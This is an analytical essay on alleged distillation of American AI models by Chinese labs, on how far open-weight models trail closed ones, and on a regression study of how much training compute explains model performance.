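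The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work has much weaker support. The agencies infer it from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. The published figures don't measure that improvement either, as EconoTimes points out. The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after that period, and R1 had been available since January 2025. The agencies may have meant the later versions of its models that DeepSeek released.

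### Attempts to stop it

The White House had made its own accusation on 23 April in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. The September advisory was more practical, recommending that labs watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

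The Next Web objects that a lab that secretly gives worse answers to customers it suspects of copying its model could hurt honest customers it wrongly suspects. More generally, a lab can't make its model hard to copy without making it somewhat harder to use. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) described the same trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping access easy.

Anthropic's early results suggest that the trade-off may be tolerable. In October it said that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, and the reasoning they could extract by a factor of 10 to 100. Some developers had to update their software, and the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. These are the company's own figures from the first weeks, and distillers have a strong incentive to adapt. At 151 million exchanges in three months, even a 90% cut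 would leave 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic's February total.

### An American lab with a Chinese teacher

Distillation also happens legally in the other direction, from Chinese models to American ones. Thinking Machines, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. The company pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, but for the first step of post-training it used synthetic data from other open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) described this as the intriguing part of the launch.

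Kimi's answers were a starting point. Thinking Machines says that this step took a small fraction of the compute, and that most went on reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at problems. The company's own comparison shows where that left the student:

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 87.2 | 87.9 | 92.6 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 54.3 | 50.7 | 80.0 |
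| Working at a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.8 | 51.3 | 84.6 |
| Factual recall (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9 | 36.9 | 68.3 |

Inkling matches its teacher on science and beats it on the other three measures, so a student model can outperform its teacher. Gudibande and colleagues expected imitators to be roughly limited by the model they copied, which makes sense for a student that only imitates, but Inkling went on to practise by itself. It is still far behind Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the table at programming. Anthropic's terms would not have allowed Thinking Machines to train Inkling on that model's outputs.

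Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters and had nearly the same post-training as the full model. It scores 88.3 on the science questions, slightly above the full model, but only 20.9 on factual recall, less than half the full model's score. Good training can get a smaller model to reason about as well as a larger one, but it doesn't increase the number of facts the model can store.

Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* gives a legal explanation for why a well-funded American lab would learn from Kimi. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from training on their models' outputs, whereas Moonshot's open weights gave Thinking Machines a lawful source. If the allegations against Moonshot are true, some of what Inkling learned may have come from Claude or GPT by way of a Chinese model. Sequoia, which invests in AI companies, would like frontier labs to sell American firms the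 right to train on their models, with a delay and with the most dangerous abilities left out. The labs would then be paid for some of what they now lose.

### Leaking advantage or lasting dependence

A frontier lab may be losing its advantage through its own product. It earns money by answering questions, and each answer is a possible training example for somebody else. The more customers it serves, the harder it is to identify those who are copying it. In *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher* (Swift, 2026), a computer scientist at the Australian National University argues that the 2023 memo was right in this respect, because whatever the best labs charge for today will be nearly free within months.

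The other reading is that the follower stays dependent. A developer that relies on distillation can't begin until the stronger model is on sale, and then it has to collect the answers, train on them and release the result. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. That is impressively quick, but it is also what a company would do if it depended on each new Claude model. Nicolas (2026) bases a defence of the labs on this dependence in *The moat is moot*. By his count, OpenAI and Anthropic each release a leading model about every eight weeks, and open models take about four months to catch up. At those rates, a lab will have released two more models by the time a rival matches its current one.

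The two readings agree on how distillation works but disagree on how much it matters. Distillation shortens a lab's advantage without ending it, so a lab can tolerate being copied if it keeps producing new abilities and each one earns back its cost before the copies arrive. A follower that no longer needed the labs would hurt them more. DeepSeek's R1 report describes distillation as an economical way to spread ability, but says that going beyond the current frontier would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A company that can afford both can compete with the labs even without copying them.

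The best test of how much the Chinese models depend on distillation would be to cut off their developers' access to the stronger models. Anthropic's October safeguards may do that, if they work. If the Chinese models then fall further behind over the following year, distillation accounted for much of their progress, and if they keep pace, it mainly saved resources. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a rougher comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance has far more money and users than most of the accused companies, so its models can't show how the others would have done without distillation.

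## Chinese open-weight models and the question of secret training data

Chinese developers can't see the text that OpenAI or Anthropic trains on. Their models still score close to the American ones, and anyone can download the weights and check the scores. Some observers conclude that the American labs' training data can't explain their success.

The conclusion depends on how close the models are and what data the Chinese developers trained them on. Outsiders can measure the gap between the models but mostly can't see the training data. A developer might have good private data of its own or have gained some of the benefit of the American data through distillation.

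### From DeepSeek V3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The leading Chinese models are all mixtures of experts. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In Kimi K3, it picks 16 out of 896. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the number used for each token, called the active parameters, determines how much computing it does. The estimate of training compute from the first section therefore uses active parameters. For DeepSeek V3, it gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

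The scores in this table come from the research group Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Eight points is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

| Model | Total parameters (active) | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | A leading closed model at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 | o3-mini, 141.6 |
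| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 671 billion (37 billion) | as V3 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 | o3, 147.3 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 140.6 | Grok 4, 147.4 |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 146.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | about 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | – | – |

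(The compute for GLM-5 and the token count for V4-Pro come from the formula. The other compute figures are Epoch AI's. DeepSeek built R1 by giving V3 further training.)

The Chinese models improved quickly, but so did their American rivals, and GLM-5 was further behind than R1 had been. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. The paper describes a real change in the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

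Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights later that month. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives neither a token count nor a training cost. Epoch AI's compute estimate for the earlier Kimi K2.5 implies about 30 trillion training tokens. If K3 was trained on the same number, its training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, six times as many as DeepSeek V3's.

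The testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57.1 on its Intelligence Index, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9, while the next-highest open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed both closed models overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use.

Comparisons on single tests need more care. In the launch post, K3 beat Fable 5 88.3 to 84.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, published later with the weights, lists Fable 5 at 88.0, which nearly erases K3's lead. K3 also won 42 to 35 on a test of very long programming jobs. But on 35% of those tasks, Fable 5's safety rules stopped it from answering and an older Claude model answered instead, which Moonshot admits may have lowered Fable 5's score. On Humanity's Last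 Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 led 53.3 to 43.5.

K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 53, well below its predecessor's earlier 59.9, so Artificial Analysis had evidently made the index harder since July. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were out by 5 November.

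The newest Chinese flagship is M4, which MiniMax announced on 3 December. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. MiniMax hasn't released the weights yet but plans to within weeks, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

DeepSeek may not make all its future flagship models free to download. On the day M4 launched, it published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for running a model on its own service and for releasing it for download. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights.

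### What $5.6 million paid for

Much of the belief that Chinese models are cheap comes from the training cost of $5.576 million in DeepSeek's technical report on V3. Training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took nearly all of those hours, and post-training took only 5,000.

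The same report states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries. DeepSeek ran the job on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million to buy at $30,000 each. V3's post-training used reasoning examples from an in-house R1 model, and the total doesn't include the cost of training that model. American agencies would count the data that DeepSeek allegedly took from American labs as another omission.

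DeepSeek's cost figure covers the final training run but leaves out the experiments used to choose the data mixture, which may be the most important omission for a question about data. A developer has to decide which web pages to keep, how much computer code to add and how often to repeat the best material, and the reliable way to decide is to train models on different mixtures and compare them. *nanochat*'s largest speed-up came from a dataset that NVIDIA had developed in this way.

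It is still a reasonable estimate of what one successful run costs a company that already knows what to do. At the same price per operation, the hypothetical K3 run above would cost about $32 million. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later disclosed for R1 covers even less, only the work of turning V3 into R1.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open model with the highest score so far, found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better, and counted the days since that date as the lag.

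The measured lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April 2026, above GPT-5 at 150.0 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and had been available since 18 November 2025. By the stricter rule, K2.6 was about five months behind at release, and the lag grew by a day each day until a better open model appeared.

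Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches 4.4 months by a different route. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted growth curves to the open and closed models and found that the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore makes the closed models' tasks longer by a factor of

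2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open model can do tasks of about seven hours. The difference hardly matters for tasks much shorter than seven hours or much longer than 12, because both models succeed or both fail.

The two studies find a similar lag but differ on whether it is shrinking or growing. In Mozilla's fit, open models double their task length every 3.9 months, so they are gaining. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so by that measure open models had slipped slightly. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and neither trend seems strong enough to extrapolate. Both are also based largely on models older than K3.

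Other measurements range from about three to seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's index score after 3.4 months. This method measures the lag only on the day an open model comes out, when it is most competitive, whereas Epoch AI also counts the weeks until the next one. The lag is longer for some specialised skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

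All of these estimates probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch AI suspects that their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The closed labs also keep some of their best models to themselves, and the estimates leave out models that outsiders can't test.

The lag still gives a rough upper limit on how much secret data could help. American labs have private data, more computing power and unpublished methods, and together these have kept them less than a year ahead on these tests. The data alone presumably accounts for only part of that lead. The limit would be higher if the Chinese models are keeping close through distillation.

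### What a file of weights leaves out

Researchers can learn very little about a model's training corpus from its weights. DeepSeek V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 59 terabytes of text at roughly four characters per token. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the model could memorise about 0.3 terabytes, or half a percent of the corpus. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages it has memorised, but they can't recover a list of the rest of its training data, let alone the data the developer discarded.

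Developers could publish that information separately, but the prominent ones don't. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. Moonshot released more than most with K3, including much of its training software. But Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot described how it collected its datasets without releasing them, so nobody could repeat the training from scratch.

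Moonshot and DeepSeek have not disclosed their training corpora, which is a serious problem for the argument that data can't have been the secret. Their success shows that a company can do without OpenAI's corpus, but it may still need a very good one of its own.

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi have each assembled training data good enough for a model not far behind the frontier. Keeping a corpus secret doesn't protect a lab's competitive position if half a dozen competitors can build an equivalent one. The evidence is weaker than six independent successes would be, because American labs or agencies have accused all six companies of drawing on the same American models.

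### How far public data goes

Fully open models allow a cleaner test because their developers publish the training data. They are best compared with models of the same size from companies that keep their data private, so that size doesn't explain any difference in performance.

In 2025, a pretrained model from Marin, an open project led from Stanford, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 on 14 of 19 standard tests. Both models have 8 billion parameters, but Marin's was trained on 12.7 trillion tokens and Meta's on about 15 trillion tokens of undisclosed data. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. In Hugging Face's tests, it outperformed models of about the same size from Meta and Alibaba. At this scale, a careful team with public data can match the results large companies get from private data, at least those from a year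 or so earlier.

OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, reaches further up. The institute compared its version with 32 billion parameters, trained to reason at length, with Alibaba's Qwen3 of the same size:

| Test | OLMo 3 Think, 32 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.5 | 90.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 58.1 | 67.3 |

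Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, six times as many as were used for OLMo 3. Much as in the BabyLM results, the smaller corpus lowers scores least where general methods matter and most where facts do. These scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the quality of Alibaba's data and how much from its quantity.

Calling these models' training data public is also slightly inaccurate. OLMo 3's developers taught it to reason partly with examples written by DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and SmolLM3's developers also used such examples. Anyone can download the examples, but the models that wrote them were trained on private corpora. The Marin comparison largely avoids this problem because it involves only pretraining.

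Enough public text exists to train a fairly large model. FineWeb contains 18.5 trillion tokens, more than the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek V3 or the 15.5 trillion used to train Kimi K2. FineWeb lacks much of the code, mathematics and non-English text in those models' training data, but much of that is available in other public collections. The 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek V4-Pro are harder to match.

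How text is prepared for training can matter as much as which text is used. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes an experiment in which Moonshot's researchers trained one model on encyclopaedia-style text repeated ten times, and another on ten different rewrites of that text, each shown once. A separate model produced the rewrites. Accuracy on a test of short factual questions was 23.8% with the repeated original and 28.9% with the rewrites, although both models had the same facts to learn from. The sources were ordinary, and a rival who knew only which articles Moonshot used would have missed the improvement, but Moonshot has now published the method.

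The fully open models in these comparisons have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, so they can't show whether public data would be enough for a model like K3. NVIDIA comes closest to testing this at a larger size. Brand and Lambert (2026) say in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that NVIDIA released the vast majority of the data for Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. They add that the Nemotron family has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models in training.

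### What may still be private

Licensed text is the most familiar kind of private data. American labs have paid publishers for access to archives, and a developer without such contracts can't legally use the same material. In practice, these licences may protect labs from lawsuits more than they keep the text from competitors. DeepSeek's paper on an earlier model, DeepSeek-VL, lists 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a site that distributes pirated copies.

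Tasks that experts write to order are harder to copy. A lab can pay lawyers or accountants to write realistic training problems, with notes on what a good answer must contain. Mozilla found that closed models had one of their clearest leads in professional work. On GDPval-AA, which compares models on such work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. A week after K3's launch the lead had shrunk to 61 points, or about 59%, so the ratings were still settling. Better expert data at the American labs could explain the gap, but so could more compute or better post-training.

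For reinforcement learning, the developer has to supply environments, which are more elaborate than text. Each one gives the model a place to try a task and includes a way to score the attempt. For programming, an environment might consist of a copy of a real software project containing a bug, a simulated computer where the model can edit and run the code, and hidden tests that pass only when the bug is gone. A developer needs thousands of these environments, and a carelessly written test teaches the model to cheat. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a blog post, says that Moonshot created 51.2 million simulated computers while training and evaluating K3.

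Two releases from the autumn of 2026 suggest how valuable such environments have become. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Its score on Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs rose from 55.95 to 61.2. Xiaomi likewise kept the base models from MiMo-V2.5 and used far more reinforcement learning to train MiMo-V2.6-Pro. According to Brand and Lambert, it was the top open model on Artificial Analysis's ranking on 20 October. Neither company needed a new pretrained model to make this progress. More compute and better software also helped, but the companies could not have used that compute without environments to train the models in.

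Xiaomi published some of its environments, which Brand and Lambert call rare at that scale. Most environments remain fully private, and they may now matter more than secret web text. American labs aren't the only ones that have them, though. Moonshot and Xiaomi built or paid for their own, and their results came within a few points of the best closed models. A lab's protection here is the cost of building good environments faster than its competitors can.

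A competitor can't buy a lab's records of how people use its products. These show which requests are common, where the model goes wrong and when customers give up. Moonshot says it based its internal tests of office work on patterns in real users' sessions, so it evidently finds such records useful. Users would also notice K3's admitted faults before a benchmark revealed them. For example, Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. A lab with more customers sees more of these failures and can correct them sooner. No published study has measured how much such records improve a model. A company that gives away its weights also loses some of this information, because people who run the model on their own machines don't send their conversations back.

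### Open models on a home computer

A model can be free and nearly as good as the best without being small, but the case against the frontier labs tends to conflate these properties. K3 is free and nearly as good as the best, but it is large. Moonshot released the weights at four bits per parameter, and they take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill nearly 60 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked data-centre chips.

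Models that fit on cheaper machines are further behind. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best model for a single server was 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single GPU was 23 points below. In July, K3 was about three points below the top and GLM-5.2 was about nine below.

A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 48 billion parameters at four bits each, and fewer in practice because the text being processed also needs memory. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, fits because it takes up about 16 gigabytes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also fits. Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 120 billion parameters, needs about 60 gigabytes. Brand and Lambert say a powerful laptop or one of NVIDIA's small desktop machines can provide that much.

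Nemotron is usable on such machines because it is a mixture of experts with only 12 billion active parameters. To produce each token, the computer has to read the active parameters, about 6 gigabytes, from memory. If it reads 300 gigabytes a second, it can produce up to 50 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. With an ordinary model, which uses all its parameters for every token, it could produce at most five a second if the model had 120 billion parameters.

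OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, gives an idea of how much capability is lost when a model is made smaller. It came out two days before GPT-5 in August 2025 and scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, against 150.0 for GPT-5. That difference is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months later.

These models aren't cheap to train either. Hugging Face used 384 H100s for 24 days to train SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters. At the $3 an hour hobbyists pay for each chip, that would cost about $660,000. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than DeepSeek V3 took. Its estimate for gpt-oss-20b is 5.5 × 10²³, which would take a gaming card about 900 years at the speed of Thomas's home training run.

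## How much of a model's performance is explained by compute

Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 differ in compute, data and training methods, so comparing the two can't show how much each of these matters. A study of many models has a better chance. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how much of the test performance of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 came from compute. They use "secret sauce" to mean an advantage that one developer has and others lack, such as better data or engineering.

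### One equation for 809 models

The test is MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions, with scores adjusted so that guessing earns 0%. Percentages are awkward to work with, because a model at 95% has little room left to improve. Mertens and colleagues therefore use log-odds. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly has odds of 4 to 1, so its log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. At 50% they are 0. The equation is

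ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the score as a fraction, C is training compute and β₀ is a constant. The period term depends on which of three periods the model was released in, and captures improvements that spread through the whole industry. The developer term is the same for all of a company's models, and would capture any advantage particular to that company. The residual covers everything else, such as fine-tuning for a particular purpose, or luck.

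The fitted value of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or 2.2. That raises a score from 50% to 69%, from 10% to 20%, or from 90% to 95%.

The equation can also express better methods as extra compute. An improvement that adds δ to the log-odds has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). Models from the last period, which began in July 2024, scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first period with the same compute and developer. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

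The same conversion gives each developer's efficiency compared with small developers:

| Developer | Efficiency (small developers = 1) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 390 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

(The ranges follow from the published standard errors, with β held at 0.789.)

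The differences between developers are large, but the estimates are precise only for companies with many models in the data. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently have no more than three each. By these estimates, OpenAI could be anywhere from several times less efficient than a small developer to hundreds of times as efficient, so the regression can't establish whether the labs at the centre of the dispute have any proprietary efficiency advantage.

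Part of Microsoft's and NVIDIA's advantage probably came from using larger models to help train small ones. Microsoft's best-known small models of the period, the Phi series, were trained largely on synthetic text. The regression includes the compute used to train a small model but not the compute used to train its larger "teacher" model. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter points out that this makes distillation look like a big gain in efficiency.

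### What made the best models better

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between developers explain 14%, and 47% is unexplained. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues used a separate calculation for their headline figure that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They took the highest-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each one's score among the terms of the equation. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. These percentages depend on the starting point for measuring compute. A starting point of about 10¹⁸ operations, near the bottom of the range in the data, reproduces both percentages, and a higher one would lower them.

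The gain from one model to the other doesn't have this problem:

| Source of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute, about 5,000 times as much | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, from a score of 30.2% to 84.6% | +2.5 |

(The entries are rounded and don't add up exactly.)

The extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. The −1.3 is the difference between how far each model scored from the equation's prediction. By the published coefficients, Llama 2 scored about 0.9 above the prediction for a Meta model of its date and compute, while GPT-4.5 scored about 0.5 below the prediction for an OpenAI model of its date and compute. OpenAI may have used the compute inefficiently, or GPT-4.5 may have had less compute than the study assumes.

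### Why method matters more for small models

Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model that could score about 15%. In January 2023 this was Google's Flan-UL2, which took 10^23.1 operations to train. Later it was NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, which took 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was about 8,000-fold.

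These results are compatible with the dominance of compute at the top because the two comparisons let different things vary. From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, compute grew by a factor of 5,000, far more than the factor of 7.5 from shared progress. When the score is fixed, the equation attributes any reduction in compute to better methods or data. The choice of models also matters, because the highest scorer tends to have used enormous compute, while the smallest model above a threshold tends to have unusually good methods or data.

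Developers also have more chances to improve a small model. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun could test an idea in minutes, but nobody can repeat a frontier training run dozens of times to see which settings work best.

Still, the 50-fold figure overstates the efficiency of NVIDIA's methods. NVIDIA made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the rest on the original model's outputs. The 10^21.4 operations match the retraining alone, so they exclude the compute used to train the original model.

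The comparison that matters for a moat is between rivals at the same time, and neither of these is quite that. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% in February 2025. DeepSeek V3, released two months earlier, scored 73.2%. Suppose GPT-4.5 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 150 times as many as V3. If compute had been the only difference, the equation would put V3 1.7 log-odds lower than GPT-4.5, at about 50%. The actual gap was 0.7 log-odds, so DeepSeek made up more than half of the predicted gap in other ways, possibly including distillation.

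### Uncertain compute figures

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. The study uses an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations from the website LifeArchitect.ai. In its list of key findings, Epoch AI names xAI's Grok 4, a later model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one-eighth of the study's figure for GPT-4.5.

The value of β is also open to question. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, it fell to 0.467, so ten times the compute would lift a score of 50% to 61%. The table gives compute's contribution to the gain of 2.5 under each combination of assumptions:

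| Value of β | GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ operations | GPT-4.5 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.789 (all models) | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.467 (larger models) | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Compute accounts for at least half the gain in each case, but the claim that it explains all of the gain depends on the top-left cell.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from LifeArchitect.ai. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, and they report that compute was still the main source of improvement. But they list V3's compute as 10^25.8 operations, which matches 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion, a calculation that counts all of V3's parameters instead of only the active ones. The correct figure is 3.3 × 10²⁴, about one-eighteenth as much. If β is unchanged, compute accounts for only about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds by which V3 beat Llama 2.

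This correction is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data could also change β. But with it, the check becomes evidence for the role of methods and data. The correction would also help explain why DeepSeek, whose main models are mixtures of experts, ranks last in efficiency among the ten major developers. If GPT-4.5 is a mixture of experts, its compute may be overestimated for the same reason.

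The data have other limits. The 809 models include many fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so they provide less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would. MMLU-Pro also tests exam knowledge, whereas the labs' customers increasingly pay for finished programming work. A second analysis, using difficult mathematics problems, gave similar results. Compute's share at the frontier was 75% and then 73%, and shared progress was worth a factor of 11.

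The most serious gap in the analysis is that Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. When they included these models, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. Epoch AI's review lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about ten times the compute on some science and mathematics tests. That is more than all the shared progress in the main analysis. The data also end in March 2025, so they exclude most of the growth in reinforcement learning, which produced much of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement.

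Grok 4 is a reason not to assume that the result holds after that date. It had the largest known training run, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the other labs' improvements in method.

### Methods that pay off at scale

The regression treats a better method as multiplying the effect of compute by the same factor for a hobbyist as for OpenAI. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate of how fast methods improve, which implies that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

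The researchers began with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed its improvements one at a time. Most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers then compared the complete model with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it. All the changes together saved a factor of 7.9 in compute. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7, so the effects of some improvements evidently overlap. Published estimates for other advances, including better data and mixtures of experts, raised the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

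Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the models. They trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text, then fitted a curve to each design's reducible loss. The loss fell as C^(−0.093) for Transformers and as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, by a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase. The fitted curves give these values:

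| Compute used by the LSTM (FLOP) | Compute a Transformer saves for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 26-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 90-fold |
| 10²² | 340-fold |

An older Transformer without four of the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. Those improvements therefore helped about equally at every size, as did a better optimizer.

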